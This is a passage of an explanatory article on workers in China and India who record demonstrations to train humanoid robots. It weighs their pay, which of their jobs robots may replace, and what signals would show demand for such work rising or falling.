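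Home cleaning has much further to go. Earlier this year, the Shenzhen company X Square and the services platform 58.com offered a cleaning robot, accompanied by an engineer and a human cleaner, for 149 yuan per three-hour visit. Split between those two people, the whole fee would come to about 25 yuan an hour each, with nothing left for the robot. The companies presumably ran the visits to test the robot and collect data rather than to make a profit.

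Zhu Kai, who manages the Shijingshan training centre in Beijing, said in China Daily's *China's robots advance from stage to shop floor* (2026) that companies shipped 23,000 humanoids within China in the first half of the year. He estimated that fewer than 5 percent were working stably on production lines, which would be fewer than 1,150 robots, and said that suitable data from real robots met less than 1 percent of demand. Zhu's centre produces this kind of data, so he has a reason to emphasise the shortage, but his low estimate for working robots fits the examples above.

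### Collectors and technicians face different futures

Collectors who repeat simple movements are the most at risk of losing work. In NVIDIA's tests of GR00T 2, five demonstrations per task were enough for a 95 percent success rate. Recordings also transfer better between robots than they used to. ForkLog's *Former Google Engineers Unveil AI for Robots with Untrained Skills* reported that when π0.7 folded T-shirts on a robot for which it had no folding data, its developers compared the results to those of operators with hundreds of hours of experience. If this works more widely, robot makers won't need to record the same chore separately for every model.

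New tasks still create work for human trainers. Liu Rui, an instructor in Xiong'an, needed more than 1,000 repetitions to teach a robot to pick something up, and another week to teach it to pick up rubbish, stand upright and put the rubbish in a bin. Zhou Xinghao, whose company in Anhui province employs more than 100 collectors, told The World of Chinese that a single reliable action can take up to 60 hours of recording. Some of his collectors spend whole shifts tying and untying shoelaces. Both accounts describe far more work than NVIDIA's five demonstrations. The best models may not have reached ordinary training grounds yet, or NVIDIA may have chosen tasks that were easier to learn.

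Supervision also affects the quality of the data. Zhou's company first asked students and parents to film themselves at home, but some folded the same shirt ten times in a row, and his engineers found nearly 90 percent of the data unusable. He now rents houses where supervisors correct collectors as they work. Home collectors could lose work if other companies do the same.

Recordings of rare manual skills are harder to replace with generated data, because developers need at least one good example to start from. The cobbler in Hebei who wears recording gear while mending shoes can show movements that a student in a mock kitchen can't. But if a few dozen good recordings are enough, a company might need him for only a week.

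The remaining human work can be written roughly as

$$L=T\,d+R\,h\,f$$

where $T$ is the number of new tasks and workplaces per year, $d$ is the hours of recording that each one needs, $R$ is the number of working robots, $h$ is the hours each robot works, and $f$ is the share of that time when a person has to help. Better models reduce $d$ and $f$, but they also make robots more useful, which increases $T$ and $R$. If $d$ falls from 60 hours to 6, collectors have as much work as before only if companies teach ten times as many tasks.

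Remote supervision probably won't create enough jobs to make up for a large fall in recording work. In Ultra's best published shift, the rate of human help was 3.6 percent. If that figure is a share of time, 50,000 robots each working 2,000 hours a year would need 3.6 million hours of help at the same rate, or 1,800 full-time jobs. The actual number would be higher because supervisors have to wait between problems, but it would still be small next to the roughly 11,400 trainers needed to produce the training grounds' expected output this year.

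Technicians have better prospects, because every new site has its own lighting, shelves and breakdowns. In October, Physical Intelligence began letting customers upload their own data, fine-tune its models and run them on their own robots. Those customers will need somebody who can choose the data, test the robot and decide when it is safe to use. Long after a company has enough recordings of towels, it may still need a person who understands why the robot dropped a towel.

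Official recognition may help some collectors move into technical work, but it doesn't guarantee that they can. China Daily reported that the new technician occupation contains two trades, robot data collector and robot trainer, so it may include people who mainly make recordings.

### Do trainers prepare their own replacements?

Many collectors don't record their own jobs. Liu Jun used to work in the car industry and now moves cups in a studio, so a robot that learns from her recordings is more likely to compete with a kitchen worker or cleaner. But she could lose her studio job once companies have enough recordings of the task. Zhang Li, the sewing-machine operator, faces a more direct risk because the camera films her doing her regular job.

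Replacing workers can even be part of the sales pitch. The data supplier Carson Lin, for example, promises factory owners future robots. There don't seem to be published figures on how many people have lost jobs to robots trained this way, but the total so far is probably small, since perhaps a thousand humanoids are working stably on China's production lines. Parcel sorters have more immediate reason to worry than people who sew or clean homes.

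The Chinese collectors in press reports talk much more about pay, boredom and sore hands than about being replaced. Some hope the robots will take over unpleasant jobs. Tang Zixiang, the technician in Chongqing, wants them to do more of the dangerous, tedious and repetitive work, and to complement people rather than simply replace them. He is well placed to benefit, since he has a postgraduate degree and his job is to train and test the robots.

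The issue has caused more public alarm in India. A video of textile workers wearing cameras spread widely in April, and news channels warned that workers were training robots to take their jobs. Shoba Kirubakaran, 40, earns $90 a month packing aprons at a factory in Karur, in southern India. She had worn a camera three times before an NPR reporter told her what the videos were for. She told the reporter, "I only know how to do this job" (*These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs*, 2026).

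Other Indian workers welcome the money. Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, 25, films herself slicing mangoes at home in Chennai for 250 rupees, or just over $2, per hour of video. In Hürriyet Daily News' *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs*, she said that nobody else would pay her that much for housework and that she might get a robot herself one day. Kirubakaran works about nine hours a day, six days a week, so she earns roughly 40 cents an hour. This comparison somewhat overstates what home recording pays, because an hour of video can take more than an hour to make.

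China and India also differ in who buys the recordings. Chinese collectors often work for local robot makers or state-backed training grounds, and the government wants the robots to work in Chinese factories. The Indian company Objectways, which supplied the cameras in Karur, sells much of its data to foreign clients, especially in the United States. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reported that many of the workers feared surveillance, job losses and a lack of legal protection.

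Robots may cost too much to replace many Indian factory workers soon. One home robot sells for $20,000, which is more than 18 years of Kirubakaran's wages, not counting electricity and repairs. Ravi Shankar, the head of Objectways, doesn't expect robots to become cheaper than workers in India. But Kirubakaran could still lose her job if a factory in a richer country used robots trained on Indian recordings to do work it now buys from India.

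### Would robots fill shortages and create better jobs?

Defenders of the industry reply that robots will do jobs nobody wants. Shankar told NPR that his Indian clients want robots to tap rubber trees, dust solar panels in remote areas and remove the stems from chillies, because they can't find enough workers. Tang's robots inspect chemical and power plants, where an accident could injure a human inspector. In such cases, a robot can help without putting anyone out of work.

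The argument is much weaker for other tasks that companies record. If a job is short of workers, employers should have vacancies they can't fill even after they raise pay. Kirubakaran has packed for ten years and wants to keep working. Liu struggled to find a new job because of her age, and a national shortage of young factory workers wouldn't help her if companies won't hire people over 40.

Yu Jiang, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Xinhua that some coachmen became drivers when cars replaced horse-drawn carriages. Not all of them did, even though coachmen already knew the streets and the customers. An apron packer who wants to become a robot technician has to learn programming, electronics and fault-finding. In October, Beijing City University started a five-day course in embodied AI for people already in the industry, which is useful but far too short to teach a packer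 those skills. Amit Basole, an economist at Azim Premji University, doubts that India's policies can adapt quickly enough to retrain displaced workers and move them into new occupations.

If each robot replaces one worker and a technician looks after 20 robots, 20 people lose their jobs for every technician hired. At that ratio, new technical jobs, even good ones, may not help the workers whose tasks the robots learned. This isn't an estimate of the effect on the whole economy, because robot factories and data companies create other jobs, and cheaper goods can increase demand.

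### Signs that demand is rising or falling

Several things would show more clearly than job adverts where the work is going:

| What to watch | Sign of rising demand | Sign of falling demand |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per effective hour for ordinary chores | Pay holds steady or rises as companies buy more hours | Pay keeps falling, or platforms stop accepting common tasks |
| Recordings needed for a new task | Training grounds still need hundreds or thousands | Ordinary customers succeed with a handful, as NVIDIA did |
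| Trainers at existing sites | Staff numbers grow along with paid orders | Sites keep their robots but cut operators |
| Help for working robots | Robots spread faster than their need for help falls | One person can supervise more robots each year, and few new robots enter service |
| Resetting and judging practice | People still put objects back and label attempts | Robots reset the scene and software reliably recognises failures |
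| Technicians per 100 installed robots | New sites keep needing long visits and repairs | Factories install and maintain robots with their existing staff |

If companies need fewer recordings per task, collectors may lose work while technicians gain it, because robots become cheap enough to install in more places. Even if each robot needs fewer technicians, the total number of technician jobs can rise if the number of robots grows fast enough. For home cleaning, the easiest sign to check is whether an engineer and a cleaner still come with the robot.
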